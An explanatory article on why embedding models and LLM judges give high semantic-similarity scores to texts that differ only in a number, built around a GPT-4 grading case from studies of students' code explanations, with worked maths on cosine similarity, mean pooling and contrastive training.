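# Why language models give high similarity scores to texts that differ in their numbers

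## What a semantic similarity score is and how models compute it

Semantic textual similarity is the degree to which two texts mean the same thing, expressed as a score on a fixed scale. For example, an expert and a student each explained the Java statement `int num = 15;`, which creates a whole-number variable called num and stores 15 in it. The expert wrote "In this program, we initialize variable num to 15", and the student wrote "creates variable integer entitled 'num' with initial value 5". The student's error matters because anything the program later does with num depends on its value. If grading software scores the two sentences as nearly equivalent and passes the answer, the mistake goes unnoticed.

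The pair comes from *Automated Assessment of Students' Code Comprehension using LLMs* (2024), by Oli, Banjade and colleagues. Human raters gave the two texts a similarity score of 0.467 out of 1, while GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, gave them 0.8. Interpreting either score requires some knowledge of what raters are supposed to judge.

### The SemEval scale

The standard scale comes from SemEval, a series of contests in which research teams run their language systems on the same test data. Agirre, Cer and colleagues (2012), in *SemEval-2012 Task 6*, organised the first contest on similarity and defined the quantity as a graded, symmetric equivalence between two pieces of text. Symmetry separates it from entailment, where one text follows from the other: a car is a vehicle, but a vehicle need not be a car. Grading separates it from paraphrase detection, which ends in a yes or a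 no. Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017), in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*, give six levels with an example of each:

| Level | What it stands for | Example pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Complete equivalence | "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin" |
| 4 | Near equivalence; only unimportant details differ | "Two boys on a couch are playing video games" and "Two boys are playing a video game" |
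| 3 | Rough equivalence; something important differs or is missing | "John said he is considered a witness but not a suspect" and "'He is not a suspect anymore,' John said" |
| 2 | No equivalence, but some details in common | "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" |
| 1 | No equivalence, but the same topic | "The woman is playing the violin" and "The young lady enjoys listening to the guitar" |
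| 0 | Complete dissimilarity | "The black dog is running through the snow" and "A race car driver is driving his car through the mud" |

For most of the 2017 data, five crowdworkers rated each pair and the organisers took the average. The raters needed no training in linguistics.

These instructions don't call for the lowest score when a pair is value-changed, meaning that the two texts have the same or nearly the same wording but state different numbers. A rater who thinks the number is unimportant should give such a pair a 4, and one who thinks it is important should give a 3. A rater who thinks the different number means the texts are not equivalent can still give a 2 for the details they share. *Studying Disinformation Narratives on Social Media with LLMs and Semantic Similarity* (2025) converts the levels to a scale from 0 to 1 by dividing by five, so those three ratings become 0.8,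 0.6 and 0.4. On that conversion, GPT-4's score for the opening pair corresponds to a 4, the rating for a pair in which the difference between 15 and 5 is an unimportant detail. The human score corresponds to about 2.3. The comparison is rough because Oli and colleagues' raters used a scale from 1 to 5, but it suggests that a good part of the disagreement is over how much the number matters.

People do rate differing numbers generously in some settings. *Why do you say they are similar?* (Lopez-Gazpio, Maritxalar and colleagues, 2016) describes how annotators compared two news headlines, "12 killed in bus accident in Pakistan" and "10 killed in road accident in NW Pakistan". They judged the headlines roughly equivalent, and when they matched the sentences piece by piece, they gave "12" and "10" a 4 out of 5. This is sensible for headlines, because both report a road accident in Pakistan with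 about a dozen dead, and early death tolls vary. The same difference between two values of a program variable would not be tolerable. The level 4 example on the official task page, SemEval's *Semantic Textual Similarity for English*, is even looser. One sentence says troops attempted to invade Kabul in May 2010, while the other gives a more exact date, May 7th, and says the US army did invade.

Sentences that contradict each other can also be rated well above the bottom of the scale. In one of the difficult pairs that Cer and colleagues list, one sentence describes a girl in water with goggles and a swimming cap, and the other describes a girl without them. Human raters gave the pair an average of 3.0. Four of the five leading systems in the comparison gave it between 4.0 and 4.8, and the fifth gave it 0.1. These scores were all far from the human average, but a system that matched the human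 raters would still have given the pair a 3.

In *C-STS* (2023), Deshpande and colleagues write the rater's hidden choice as a formula. Suppose that two sentences can agree or disagree on several separate aspects, and let $\text{sim}_i$ be their similarity on aspect $i$. The overall rating is then

$$\text{sim}(s_1,s_2)=\sum_i w_i\,\text{sim}_i(s_1,s_2),\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

where each $w_i$ is the weight that the rater privately gives to that aspect. The opening pair makes a simple illustration. Split it into the action (setting up a variable), the variable's name and its value, and count the first two as full agreement and the value as none. The rating is then 1 minus the weight on the value. A weight of 0.2 yields GPT-4's 0.8, while the human 0.467 takes a weight of just over a half. Nobody measured these weights, and a rater may not think in this way at all. The arithmetic does make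 plain that two raters can see the same error and report very different scores.

Deshpande and colleagues addressed this by naming one aspect in advance and asking for similarity on that aspect alone. In *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024) relabelled 2,834 of the resulting examples and disagreed with the original label on 55% of them. One cause was that conditions such as "number of people" do not fit a five-grade scale, because two exact numbers are either equal or not. For these conditions, they allowed only the lowest and highest grades, plus a 3 for comparisons like "3" with "several". *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025) uses a similar rule in its instructions for a language model, which is to label a pair 5 if both sentences mention the same number of entities. If the condition is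 the value of num, the opening pair should therefore get the lowest score.

### Topic, meaning and correctness

People often want a similarity score to tell them whether two texts are about the same thing, whether they have the same meaning, and whether the answer is correct. The two sentences in the opening pair are about the same thing, since both describe giving the variable num its first value. They differ in meaning, because one gives the value as 15 and the other as 5, so they cannot both be true of the same statement. Checking the code shows that the student's answer is also wrong.

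Researchers call closeness of topic relatedness. Cer and colleagues give the example of "night" and "day", which are highly related but not particularly similar. Contradiction lowers relatedness little and may even accompany it, because two sentences must share a subject to contradict each other. SICK is a dataset of nearly 10,000 sentence pairs with human ratings of relatedness, and *Determining Semantic Textual Similarity using Natural Deduction Proofs* (2017) reports that its contradictory pairs tend to score slightly above the average. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) objects that the SemEval scale does not fully separate relatedness from similarity, because the scale is meant to measure equivalence but levels 1 and 2 give credit for a common topic or common details.

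A similarity score is even further from measuring correctness, because correctness depends on how the answer relates to the program, and the score only compares the answer with another text. Oli and colleagues explicitly assume that the grader deems a student's explanation correct if it is similar to the expert's reference answer. Another example from their data shows that a correct explanation can also get a low similarity rating. For the statement `int divisor = 2;` the expert wrote "We define variable divisor to store the smallest divisor of the number", and a student wrote "we initialize another variable named divisor with the value 2". The student is right, but the expert explained what the variable is for and the student explained what the line does. The human similarity rating was 0.33, lower than the rating for the explanation that had 5 instead of 15. Both ratings are reasonable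 as ratings of similarity, but a teacher who used them as marks would rank the student with the wrong number above the student who was right.

The same problem occurs with physics answers. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) describes a small set of statements designed so that similarly worded ones could differ in correctness. The statements concern the work done by a Carnot engine, an idealised heat engine. An OpenAI embedding model tended to group them by surface features, largely regardless of whether they were correct.

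Lopez-Gazpio and colleagues tested whether people would accept similarity scores as grades. Four volunteers played inspectors checking a professor's marking. They saw the professor's headline for a news story, a student's headline, and a grade, which was in fact the similarity score between the two. When the grades came with no further explanation, the volunteers' agreement with them averaged 7.4 out of 10. That is decent for news headlines, though four people and 48 headline pairs make a very small test. The result gives little reason to trust such grades when a single digit decides whether an answer is right.

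### Embeddings and the cosine

A machine can produce the score in two main ways. The older one uses a model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the text, and then measures how close the two vectors are. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, for instance, returns 1,536 numbers for an input of any permitted length.

The model first splits the text into tokens, each of which may be a word, a piece of a word, a whole number or part of a number. It computes a vector for every token and then pools these into one vector for the whole text. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) lists the usual pooling methods: averaging all the token vectors, keeping the vector of a single special token that serves as a summary, or, less often, taking the maximum in each position. The model processes each text separately, so it never directly compares a 15 in one text with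 a 5 in the other. It compares only the two pooled vectors, and the number was just one of the many tokens that went into each.

The comparison is nearly always the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors (multiply them position by position and add up the results) divided by the product of their lengths. For example, let $a=(4,3)$ and $b=(3,4)$. Their dot product is $4\times3+3\times4=24$ and both have length 5, so the cosine is $24/25=0.96$, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. The cosine between $a$ and $(-3,4)$ is 0 because they are at a right angle. The cosine between $a$ and $(8,6)$ is 1 because they point the same way; it doesn't matter that $(8,6)$ is twice as long. OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1, so their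 cosine is just the dot product. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* documentation describes the vectors as measuring the "relatedness" of texts, a term for closeness of topic.

The same formula works without a trained model, and SemEval used it as a baseline. The baseline gives every word its own dimension, with a value of 1 if the word occurs in the sentence and 0 if it does not, and takes the cosine. The result depends only on lexical overlap, the share of words that two texts have in common. The expert's sentence and the student's have nine words each and share two, "variable" and "num", so the baseline gives $2/9$, or 0.22. If another student copied the expert's sentence but changed 15 to 5, eight of the nine words would match and the score would be 0.89, although the error is the same. In a sentence of a hundred different words, the score would be 0.99. The baseline is crude, but in 2017 its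 average correlation with human ratings was 0.537, enough for 23rd place among 44 full submissions. It cannot explain GPT-4's 0.8 for the opening pair, however, because those two sentences share so few words.

A cosine of 0.8 also doesn't mean the same thing as a human rating of 0.8. SemEval ranked systems by Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, regardless of their units. A system whose scores all fell between 0.7 and 0.9 could therefore correlate perfectly with the human ratings. No one can say which cosine corresponds to "mostly equivalent" for a given model until its scores have been compared with human ratings on that kind of text. A system can also have a high correlation despite a few large errors. The system that gave 4.8 to the pair about the girl with and without goggles had a correlation of about 0.85 on the English pairs, the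 second best in the contest.

### Language models as judges

The other way to get a score is to ask an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score or compare texts, which writes the score as part of its reply. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) distinguishes pairwise comparison, in which the judge picks the better of two responses, from direct assessment, in which it gives one response an absolute score. Grading mostly requires an absolute score. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), for example, a judge marks one student's mathematics solution at a time against a reference answer and a rubric, which involves assessing logical validity, missing steps and partial credit.

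Unlike an embedding model, the judge reads both texts together and can compare 15 with 5 directly. How it treats the difference depends partly on the prompt. One sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instructs the judge to reason step by step and then give a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The book also describes a version that supplies a reference answer, for factual questions on which the judge's knowledge may be unreliable.

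Oli and colleagues' simplest prompt was much less detailed. It requested only a similarity score for two sentences, from 0 (minimal similarity) to 1 (maximal similarity), with no other text. It didn't define the values in between or explain how to treat numbers, so the model had to determine how much a wrong value should affect the score. Their chain-of-thought prompt, which instructs the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, added worked examples and an instruction to discuss how the texts differ. Neither prompt included the line of code, so GPT-4 could detect that the expert and the student disagreed about num, but its only evidence of which was right was the expert's sentence.

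## A case report from grading students' explanations of code

The explanation with 5 in place of 15 comes from a study that Oli and colleagues posted in December 2023. Explaining a program to themselves line by line helps students learn from it, but somebody has to check the explanations. The study tested whether language models could do this part of a tutor's work by comparing each explanation with an expert's. The researchers tried nine models on about 1,770 pairs of sentences, and the best of them agreed well with human raters. The wrong value of num is the only failure they print in full.

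### The pairs and the human ratings

To build the corpus in *SelfCode*, Chapagain, Risha and colleagues had 30 crowd workers from the United States and Canada explain ten short Java programs line by line. These "students" qualified by answering at least two of three multiple-choice programming questions correctly.

Workers and experts sometimes wrote several sentences about one line of code, so the researchers split the explanations into single sentences and paired those. A good explanation can therefore get a low rating if it is paired with an expert sentence that makes a different point. One worker explained `int num = 15;` with "declare a integer called num, and assign it's value with 15". Raters gave this a 5 when it was paired with the expert's "In this program, we initialize variable num to 15", but a 2 when it was paired with the same expert's remark that num could start at any positive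 integer greater than 1.

Three doctoral students rated each pair on this scale:

| Rating | Meaning | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Equivalent | 62 |
| 4 | Almost equivalent | 253 |
| 3 | Medium coverage of the expert's concepts | 419 |
| 2 | Low coverage of the expert's concepts | 507 |
| 1 | Incorrect or irrelevant | 529 |

The scale has no obvious place for an explanation that covers everything but gets one value wrong. Such an explanation fits the word "incorrect", which would make it a 1, but its coverage of concepts would make it a 3 or a 4. The raters also settled their larger disagreements until the three ratings for all but a couple of pairs were within one point of each other. Chapagain and colleagues report an agreement of 0.99 on a statistic whose maximum is 1, but they counted a one-point difference as agreement, so 0.99 overstates how unanimous the raters were.

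### The models and their correlations

The simplest scorers Oli and colleagues tested were two ready-made ones. BERTScore, which compares two texts through the embeddings of their individual tokens, had a Pearson correlation of 0.573 with the human ratings. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which makes one embedding per text, had a correlation of 0.61. Three embedding models did much better after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). all-mpnet reached 0.81, RoBERTa 0.80 and CodeBERT 0.797. CodeBERT's earlier training on program code gave it no advantage.

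The other four models were LLM judges, and each received four kinds of prompt. Two asked for a bare score, on a scale of 1 to 5 or 0 to 1. A few-shot prompt added pairs with their scores as examples, and a chain-of-thought prompt added three pairs with written reasoning. The Pearson correlations were:

| Model | Bare score, 1 to 5 | Bare score, 0 to 1 | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
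| GPT-3.5 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

GPT-4 did best with the chain-of-thought prompt, matching the best fine-tuned model without any training on the corpus. The failure happened under this same prompt. Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, did badly because its scores bunched between 0.8 and 1. A model that gives nearly everything at least 0.8 will also give a high score to a text with a wrong number, even if it can detect the difference.

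### The wrong value, step by step

In response to the chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4 first wrote that both texts initialise a variable named num. It then wrote that "the initial values they assign to 'num' are different", and correctly matched 5 to the student's text and 15 to the expert's. It followed this comparison with "Thus" and a score of 0.8.

GPT-4 read both numbers correctly and identified that they differed. Its error was in converting the difference into a score, so Oli and colleagues' classification of the error as one of numerical reasoning doesn't quite fit. Other experiments have also found that LLM judges make errors at this step.

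The prompt gave GPT-4 little help with that step. In the first of its three worked examples, both texts describe declaring an array, one adds the type of the elements, and the score is 0.87. In another, the texts describe the same check on a divisor with a different emphasis, and the score is 0.75. The third compares the words "Loop start" with a full sentence about when a loop continues, and the score is 0.2. None of the examples contains a wrong number or any other factual mistake. A model that imitates them could easily learn to give around 0.8 to two texts that describe the same action with one stated difference. GPT-4's reply follows the examples' layout closely, from the opening "Both texts" to the final "Thus". This explanation is a guess, because nobody reran the pair with different examples. The GPT-4 grader in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026)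 had more guidance, because its prompt included correct and incorrect sample answers for the specific question.

The printed prompts include no statement that a wrong value matters. They also don't give GPT-4 the line of code, and without it the two sentences could describe two versions of the same program. The program finds the smallest divisor of a number, and it would work just as well starting from 5.

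The missing code matters even more when the expert's sentence contains no number. Another program in the corpus has an array of eleven integers. One worker called it "an integer array with 5 values" and then claimed that a loop over it would run 4 times, when it runs 10. The expert had written only that the array holds "the specified numbers". The two texts don't conflict, so a judge that is given only them can't catch the error. The human raters gave the description of the array a 3.

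The raters were not very severe on the 5 in place of 15 either. Oli and colleagues give the benchmark for that pair as 0.46666667, which is what you get if three ratings add up to 7 and you divide by the maximum of 15. Two other benchmarks in the study, 1 and 0.33, fit the same rule with sums of 15 and 5. If the three raters were within a point of each other, as they nearly always were, a sum of 7 can only be 2, 2 and 3. This is an inference, because the study doesn't include the individual ratings. If it is right, none of the raters chose the level marked "incorrect".

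The raters did penalise the wrong number, by roughly two points out of a possible four. Against the same expert sentence, two workers who gave the value as 15 got a 5 and a 4, and a worker who wrote "Initialize num to some number" got a 3. The wrong value got an average of 2.33, somewhat lower than the rating for giving no value.

The gap between the human graders and GPT-4 is also wider than it looks from their scores of 0.467 and 0.8. The human score is a 1-to-5 rating divided by 5, so it can't be lower than 0.2, while GPT-4 could go down to 0. That puts 0.467 only a third of the way up the human range.

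### What a single case can establish

Two further pairs, which Oli and colleagues print as examples of good scoring, help to put the failure in proportion:

| Line of code | Student's explanation | Human score | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `System.out.println("The integer is positive.");` | Right, but leaves out a condition that the expert mentions | 1 | 0.8 |
| `int num = 15;` | Gives the value as 5 | 0.467 | 0.8 |
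| `int divisor = 2;` | Right, but omits the purpose that the expert explains | 0.33 | 0.6 |

GPT-4 scored the divisor explanation 0.27 too high and the explanation with the wrong value 0.33 too high. Most of the second error could therefore be ordinary leniency rather than a problem with numbers. The tie between the first two rows is harder to excuse, because a correct explanation and a wrong one both got 0.8 and no pass mark can separate them.

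Oli and colleagues don't report GPT-4's score for the same student sentence with the correct number, "with initial value 15". If that score were also 0.8, the wrong number would have had no effect. If it were 1, the wrong number would have lowered the score by 0.2, a small penalty. They also don't report the score all-mpnet gave the pair, so we can't tell from this case whether an embedding model would have done better.

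The paper also gives no count or rate. It says that LLMs assign high scores to pairs of this kind, but it prints only one pair. That pair shows that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 could state a numerical difference and still return a high similarity score, but not how often this happened. Many lines in the corpus, such as `scan.close();`, contain no number, so the failure could be rare in these data even if GPT-4 made it at every opportunity.

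### Why a correlation of 0.81 does not rule the error out

Pearson's correlation depends on how far each score lies from its average. With $h_i$ for the human score of pair $i$, $g_i$ for the model's score, and $\bar h$ and $\bar g$ for the averages, it is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(g_i-\bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2\;\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)^2}}$$

The average human rating in the corpus, calculated from the number of pairs at each level, is 2.33, or 0.466 after division by 5. By coincidence, this is almost the same as the human score for the pair with the wrong value of num. The first bracket for that pair is therefore close to zero, and so is its term in the numerator, whatever score GPT-4 gives. The mistake enters the formula only through the spread of GPT-4's scores, where it is one of 1,770 terms.

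If GPT-4's scores had the same average and spread as the human ones, correcting its 0.8 to 0.467 would raise the correlation from 0.8100 to about 0.8105. If the corpus held twenty such pairs and GPT-4 got them all wrong, correcting all of them would raise it to only 0.82. The effect would be larger if the raters had given the wrong value the lowest rating, but a single correction would still add only about 0.002, which is too little to notice when choosing between models by their correlations.

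The same arithmetic applies to a more recent figure. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.82 between an LLM judge and a human expert on 100 answers. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 5 for how well it covered the main teaching points of an expert's answer. An answer can cover the point that a variable gets a starting value and still state the wrong value.

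### Later studies of the same task

The Memphis group's next study, *Can LLMs Identify Gaps and Misconceptions in Students' Code Explanations?* (Oli, Banjade and colleagues, 2025), tested the models more fairly by including the code in the prompt and asking directly what was wrong or missing. To create wrong explanations, the group put a logical error into a program and changed the expert's explanation to match. Some errors were numerical in effect, such as an array or loop that was off by one. Three human annotators then read the models' feedback on a sample of 220 correct, incomplete and wrong explanations.

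GPT-4's feedback scored between 0.38 and 0.49 out of 1 for accurately identifying the student's errors. Adding the expert's explanation to the prompt made almost no difference for Java (0.44 with it, 0.43 without). The models could usually tell a sound explanation from a faulty one, but they struggled to say what the fault was. In the case of num, by contrast, GPT-4 named the fault precisely but scored the answer as if the fault hardly mattered. When explanations were complete and correct, the models still invented problems 27% of the time, and 34% of the time when harmless typos were added. Fine-tuning helped, and the best model reached 0.67 for identifying errors. Oli and colleagues do not break the results down by type of error, so there is no separate figure for off-by-one errors.

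The study also unintentionally tested BERTScore, which the group used to compare the models' feedback with the feedback they wanted. On the Java programs, GPT-4's and Llama 3's feedback both had a BERTScore of 0.82 under certain prompts, but the human annotators gave GPT-4 0.44 for identifying errors and Llama 3 0.20.

*Evaluating Correctness of Student Code Explanations* (Lekshmi-Narayanan and Brusilvosky, 2024) tested whether similarity to an expert's text separates correct explanations from incorrect ones. It compared 1,234 pairs containing a correct student explanation with 70 containing an incorrect one. The average BERTScore was 0.894 for the correct explanations and 0.874 for the incorrect ones, with standard deviations of 0.024 and 0.028. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen correct explanation outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one about 71% of the time,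 where chance is 50%. On the same assumption, the figure is about 77% for METEOR, an older measure based mostly on matching words.

Those explanations came from students in an introductory Java study, and *SelfCode 2.0* (Chapagain, Lekshmi Narayanan and colleagues) describes the full set of 3,019 pairs. Two raters judged similarity and correctness separately. Their agreement beyond chance was between 0.76 and 0.93 for similarity, again counting a one-point difference as agreement, but ranged from just below zero to 0.37 for correctness. This measure can be low even when raters usually agree if nearly every answer is correct, and the raw agreement on correctness was 88%. Still, the human labels are unreliable for the few wrong answers, which are the ones a grader has to find.

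The most recent study, *Exploring the Effectiveness of Using LLMs for Automated Assessment of Student Self–Explanations* (Lekshmi-Narayanan, Hassany and Brusilovsky, 2026), reports an accuracy of 0.96 for GPT-3.5 and 0.65 for the best similarity method, the cosine between OpenAI embeddings. These figures appear to favour LLM judges. The GPT-3.5 prompt included the program and the line of code but not the expert's explanation, and it asked for a verdict of correct or incorrect without reasons.

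The detailed counts show that the two approaches were tested on different data. The similarity methods were tested on equal numbers of correct and incorrect explanations, and another language model wrote the incorrect ones. The counts for GPT-3.5 add up to only the original student data, in which 1,794 explanations were correct and 60 were not. A grader that passed every student would have an accuracy of 0.97 on those data. With the prompt that produced the 0.96, GPT-3.5 caught 14 of the 60 wrong explanations. With a prompt that left "correct" undefined, it caught 1, also at an accuracy of 0.96. A third prompt, which required the student to explain why the line is there, caught 31 but also failed 337 students who were right. The embedding method passed 1,094 of its 1,794 wrong explanations, or 61%. These figures can't show which approach is better, but the embedding method and GPT-3.5 with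 the 0.96 prompt both passed most of the wrong explanations.

Lekshmi-Narayanan and colleagues do not report how many of the 60 wrong explanations contained a wrong number. GPT-3.5 was also about three years old when the study appeared in May 2026, so its results are a poor guide to current models. In *Automated Assessment of Student Self-Explanation in Code Comprehension Using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chapagain and Rus (2025) fine-tuned even smaller models, BERT and three related ones, to judge students' explanations. None of these grading studies can show how often a 2026 model would pass a student who wrote 5 instead of 15.

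## Analysis of embeddings: why a changed number moves the vector so little

GPT-4 could compare the two values of num directly, but with an embedding model, the difference between 15 and 5 can affect the similarity score only by moving the text's vector. How far the vector moves depends on how the model combines the text's tokens and, above all, on what the model's training rewarded.

### How a number enters the model

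Language models split numbers into tokens in different ways. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen, PaLM and the early Llama models split every number into single digits, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a separate token for each number of up to three digits. For example, 578 is one token in Llama 3 but three in Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 (*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, 2026). Other models cut long numbers into groups of three digits and then break up any group missing from their vocabulary. *TokSuite* (2025) gives the example of "username12345", which can become "username", "1", "23" and "45". An embedding model built from one of these language models normally splits text the same way.

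However a number is split into tokens, the model looks up a learned vector for each token from a long list. A token's place in that list has nothing to do with quantity, so the model can only learn from training that 15 is three times 5 or comes just before 16. Awkward splitting probably makes this harder, but it can't be the main problem, because Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) found in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* that most embedding models did only slightly better when the numbers were written in words.

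### A toy model of averaging

With mean pooling, the most common way of combining the token vectors, a text of $n$ tokens with vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ gets the embedding

$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}x_t$$

Each of the $n$ tokens has a weight of $1/n$, so a number that determines whether the sentence is true counts no more than "the". *Towards Improved Sentence Representations using Token Graphs* (2026) calls this signal dilution.

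A small calculation shows how much dilution to expect. Take a sentence of ten tokens, one of which is 15, and assume that all the token vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Let $e_{10}$ be the vector for 15 and $e_{11}$ the vector for 5. The two versions of the sentence have the embeddings

$$a=\tfrac{1}{10}(e_1+\dots+e_9+e_{10}),\qquad b=\tfrac{1}{10}(e_1+\dots+e_9+e_{11})$$

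Nine tokens match, so the dot product is $9/100$. Each embedding has a squared length of $10/100$, which makes the cosine $9/10$. The SemEval word-counting baseline uses the same arithmetic.

Real token vectors are not at right angles, and they usually have something in common. To imitate this, add the same vector $c$ to every token, again with length 1 and at a right angle to all the others. The ten copies of $c$ point the same way, so they add up to a vector of length 10, with a squared length of 100. The ten individual parts point in different directions, and their sum has a squared length of only 10. The cosine becomes

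$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{100+9}{100+10}=\frac{109}{110}\approx 0.991$$

The same method gives the cosine for other changes to the sentence:

| Change to the ten-token sentence | Cosine without a shared part | Cosine with a shared part |
|---|---|---|
| 15 becomes 5 | 0.900 | 0.991 |
| 15 becomes 16 | 0.900 | 0.991 |
| 15 becomes "fifteen" | 0.900 | 0.991 |
| Synonyms replace three words, and the number stays right | 0.700 | 0.973 |
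| Every token changes | 0.000 | 0.909 |

Changing 15 to 5 lowers the similarity score exactly as much as changing it to 16, because the vector for 15 is at a right angle to the vectors for both 5 and 16. The size of the numerical error has no effect. Writing the correct value as a word, "fifteen", lowers the score by the same amount. A student who copies the reference answer but gets the number wrong also scores higher than one who replaces three of its words and gets the number right.

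If the toy model splits numbers into digits, a larger numerical error can lower the cosine less than a smaller one. The sentence with 15 now has eleven tokens, and changing 15 to 16 replaces one of them, which gives a cosine of $10/11$, or 0.909. Changing 15 to 5 only removes the token "1" and leaves the other ten unchanged, which gives a cosine of $10/\sqrt{110}$, or 0.953.

### Where real encoders differ

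In a real model, the vectors for 15 and 5 probably resemble each other, since both numbers are small whole numbers that occur in similar contexts. If the cosine between these two vectors were 0.6 instead of 0, the sentences in the first version of the toy model would have a cosine of 0.96 instead of 0.9. The vector for 15 might also be closer to the vector for 16 than to the one for 5, and then the size of the error would have some effect on the cosine.

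The more important difference is attention, which updates each token's vector using the other tokens in the text. After several rounds, the vectors for "initialize" and "num" also contain some information about the number next to them. Changing one number can therefore alter all ten vectors and move the embedding further than the toy model allows. Attention can also reduce this movement by filling the number's own vector with information about its surroundings. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) found that token vectors within the same sentence were especially close together in RoBERTa, a sign that each one carries a lot of its context.

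Some models use the vector of a single token as the embedding instead of averaging over all tokens. The BGE models use a special token, and E5-Mistral uses the last token. In these models the number has no fixed weight of $1/n$ and affects the embedding only through attention, which could in principle give it a large influence or none.

Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, measured how much different kinds of word influence the sentence embeddings of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that averages its token vectors. They split the token vectors from 20,000 English sentences into 64 recurring components and calculated how much each component contributed to the embeddings. One component responded mainly to numerals such as 400 and 1500, and its contribution was limited. Nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most. However, the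 calculation averages over all the sentences, many of which presumably contain no numeral, so it doesn't show how much a number contributes to a sentence that has one.

The architecture allows an encoder to give a number more weight. An encoder could learn to produce very different embeddings for 15 and 5 if its training penalised it for giving them similar ones.

### What contrastive training rewards

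Most embedding models learn by contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of related texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. The related texts come from sources that supply many pairs. *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (2025) lists web page titles with their text, paper titles with their abstracts, and forum questions with their answers. The model all-mpnet-base-v2 was trained on more than a billion pairs. A paper's title seldom repeats the figures in its abstract, so a model can usually match the two without using the numbers.

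The unrelated texts are mostly the partners of other pairs in the same training batch. *Training Sparse Mixture Of Experts Text Embedding Models* (2025) gives the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. For a single text, it is equal to

$$L=\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{k}e^{(s_k-s_+)/\tau}\Bigr)$$

Here $s_+$ is the text's similarity score (usually the cosine) with its true partner, $s_k$ is its score with the $k$-th unrelated text, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a small number that magnifies differences between scores. The loss is close to zero when the true partner scores well above all the unrelated texts.

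Suppose the temperature is 0.05, the true partner scores 0.8, and a thousand texts on other topics score 0.1 each. Each of those texts has only $e^{-14}$ times the true partner's weight in the loss, less than a millionth, so the loss is about 0.0008. The model can learn almost nothing more from this example, even if it can't distinguish 15 from 5. Now add a copy of the true partner with a different number, and let it score 0.79. The loss rises to about 0.6, and the model can reduce it only by separating the two values. Training on such examples teaches the model the difference, but random batches rarely contain them.

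*Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025) describes the training task as trivial when the negatives are only random texts, because the model soon gives them very low scores. The usual remedy is to search for hard negatives, texts that look similar to the true partner but are not labelled as a match. Copies of the true partner with a changed number would be ideal hard negatives, but a common safeguard tends to exclude them because it rejects candidates that score too close to the true partner. In *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which covers models for searching page images, a candidate must score below 95% of the true partner's score. *Fantastic (small) Retrievers* applies the same threshold to text. If the true partner scores 0.8, the cut-off is 0.76, and a copy with one changed number would probably score above it and be excluded.

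The safeguard is useful because most training sets label only a few of the correct matches. An unlabelled text with a very high score is often another correct answer, and training the model to reject it would do harm. But the filter can't distinguish a second correct answer from a nearly identical wrong one. It presumably removes texts with changed values too, though this is an inference from the rule. The inference fits Deng and colleagues' explanation of their own results, that training concentrates on similarity between whole sentences or paragraphs and misses details such as numbers.

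### Why some models give nearly every pair a high cosine

The shared part also makes the effect of a changed number look smaller by narrowing the range of possible scores. In the last row of the toy table, two sentences with no tokens in common have a cosine of 0.909, so all scores lie between 0.909 and 1. A value-changed pair at 0.991 falls short of 1 by a tenth of that range, the same proportion as without the shared part.

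Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the cosine between random pairs of texts in 19 models. The averages for five of them show how much the scale varies:

| Model | Average cosine of two random texts |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.954 |
| E5-large | 0.696 |
| BGE-base | 0.316 |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 |

A cosine of 0.95 between two all-mpnet-base embeddings is strong evidence that the texts are similar, but with RoBERTa-base without further training, it is slightly below the average for two random texts.

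Such a score can easily mislead. For example, in *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) had four language models answer 11,515 questions from Reddit and compared each answer with a summary of the human replies. For every model, the mean cosine between averaged RoBERTa-large vectors was between 0.991 and 0.995. Lexical overlap was very low, with BLEU-1, which counts shared words and penalises short answers, below 8%. Krishnappa and colleagues conclude that the models preserved the meaning while using different words.

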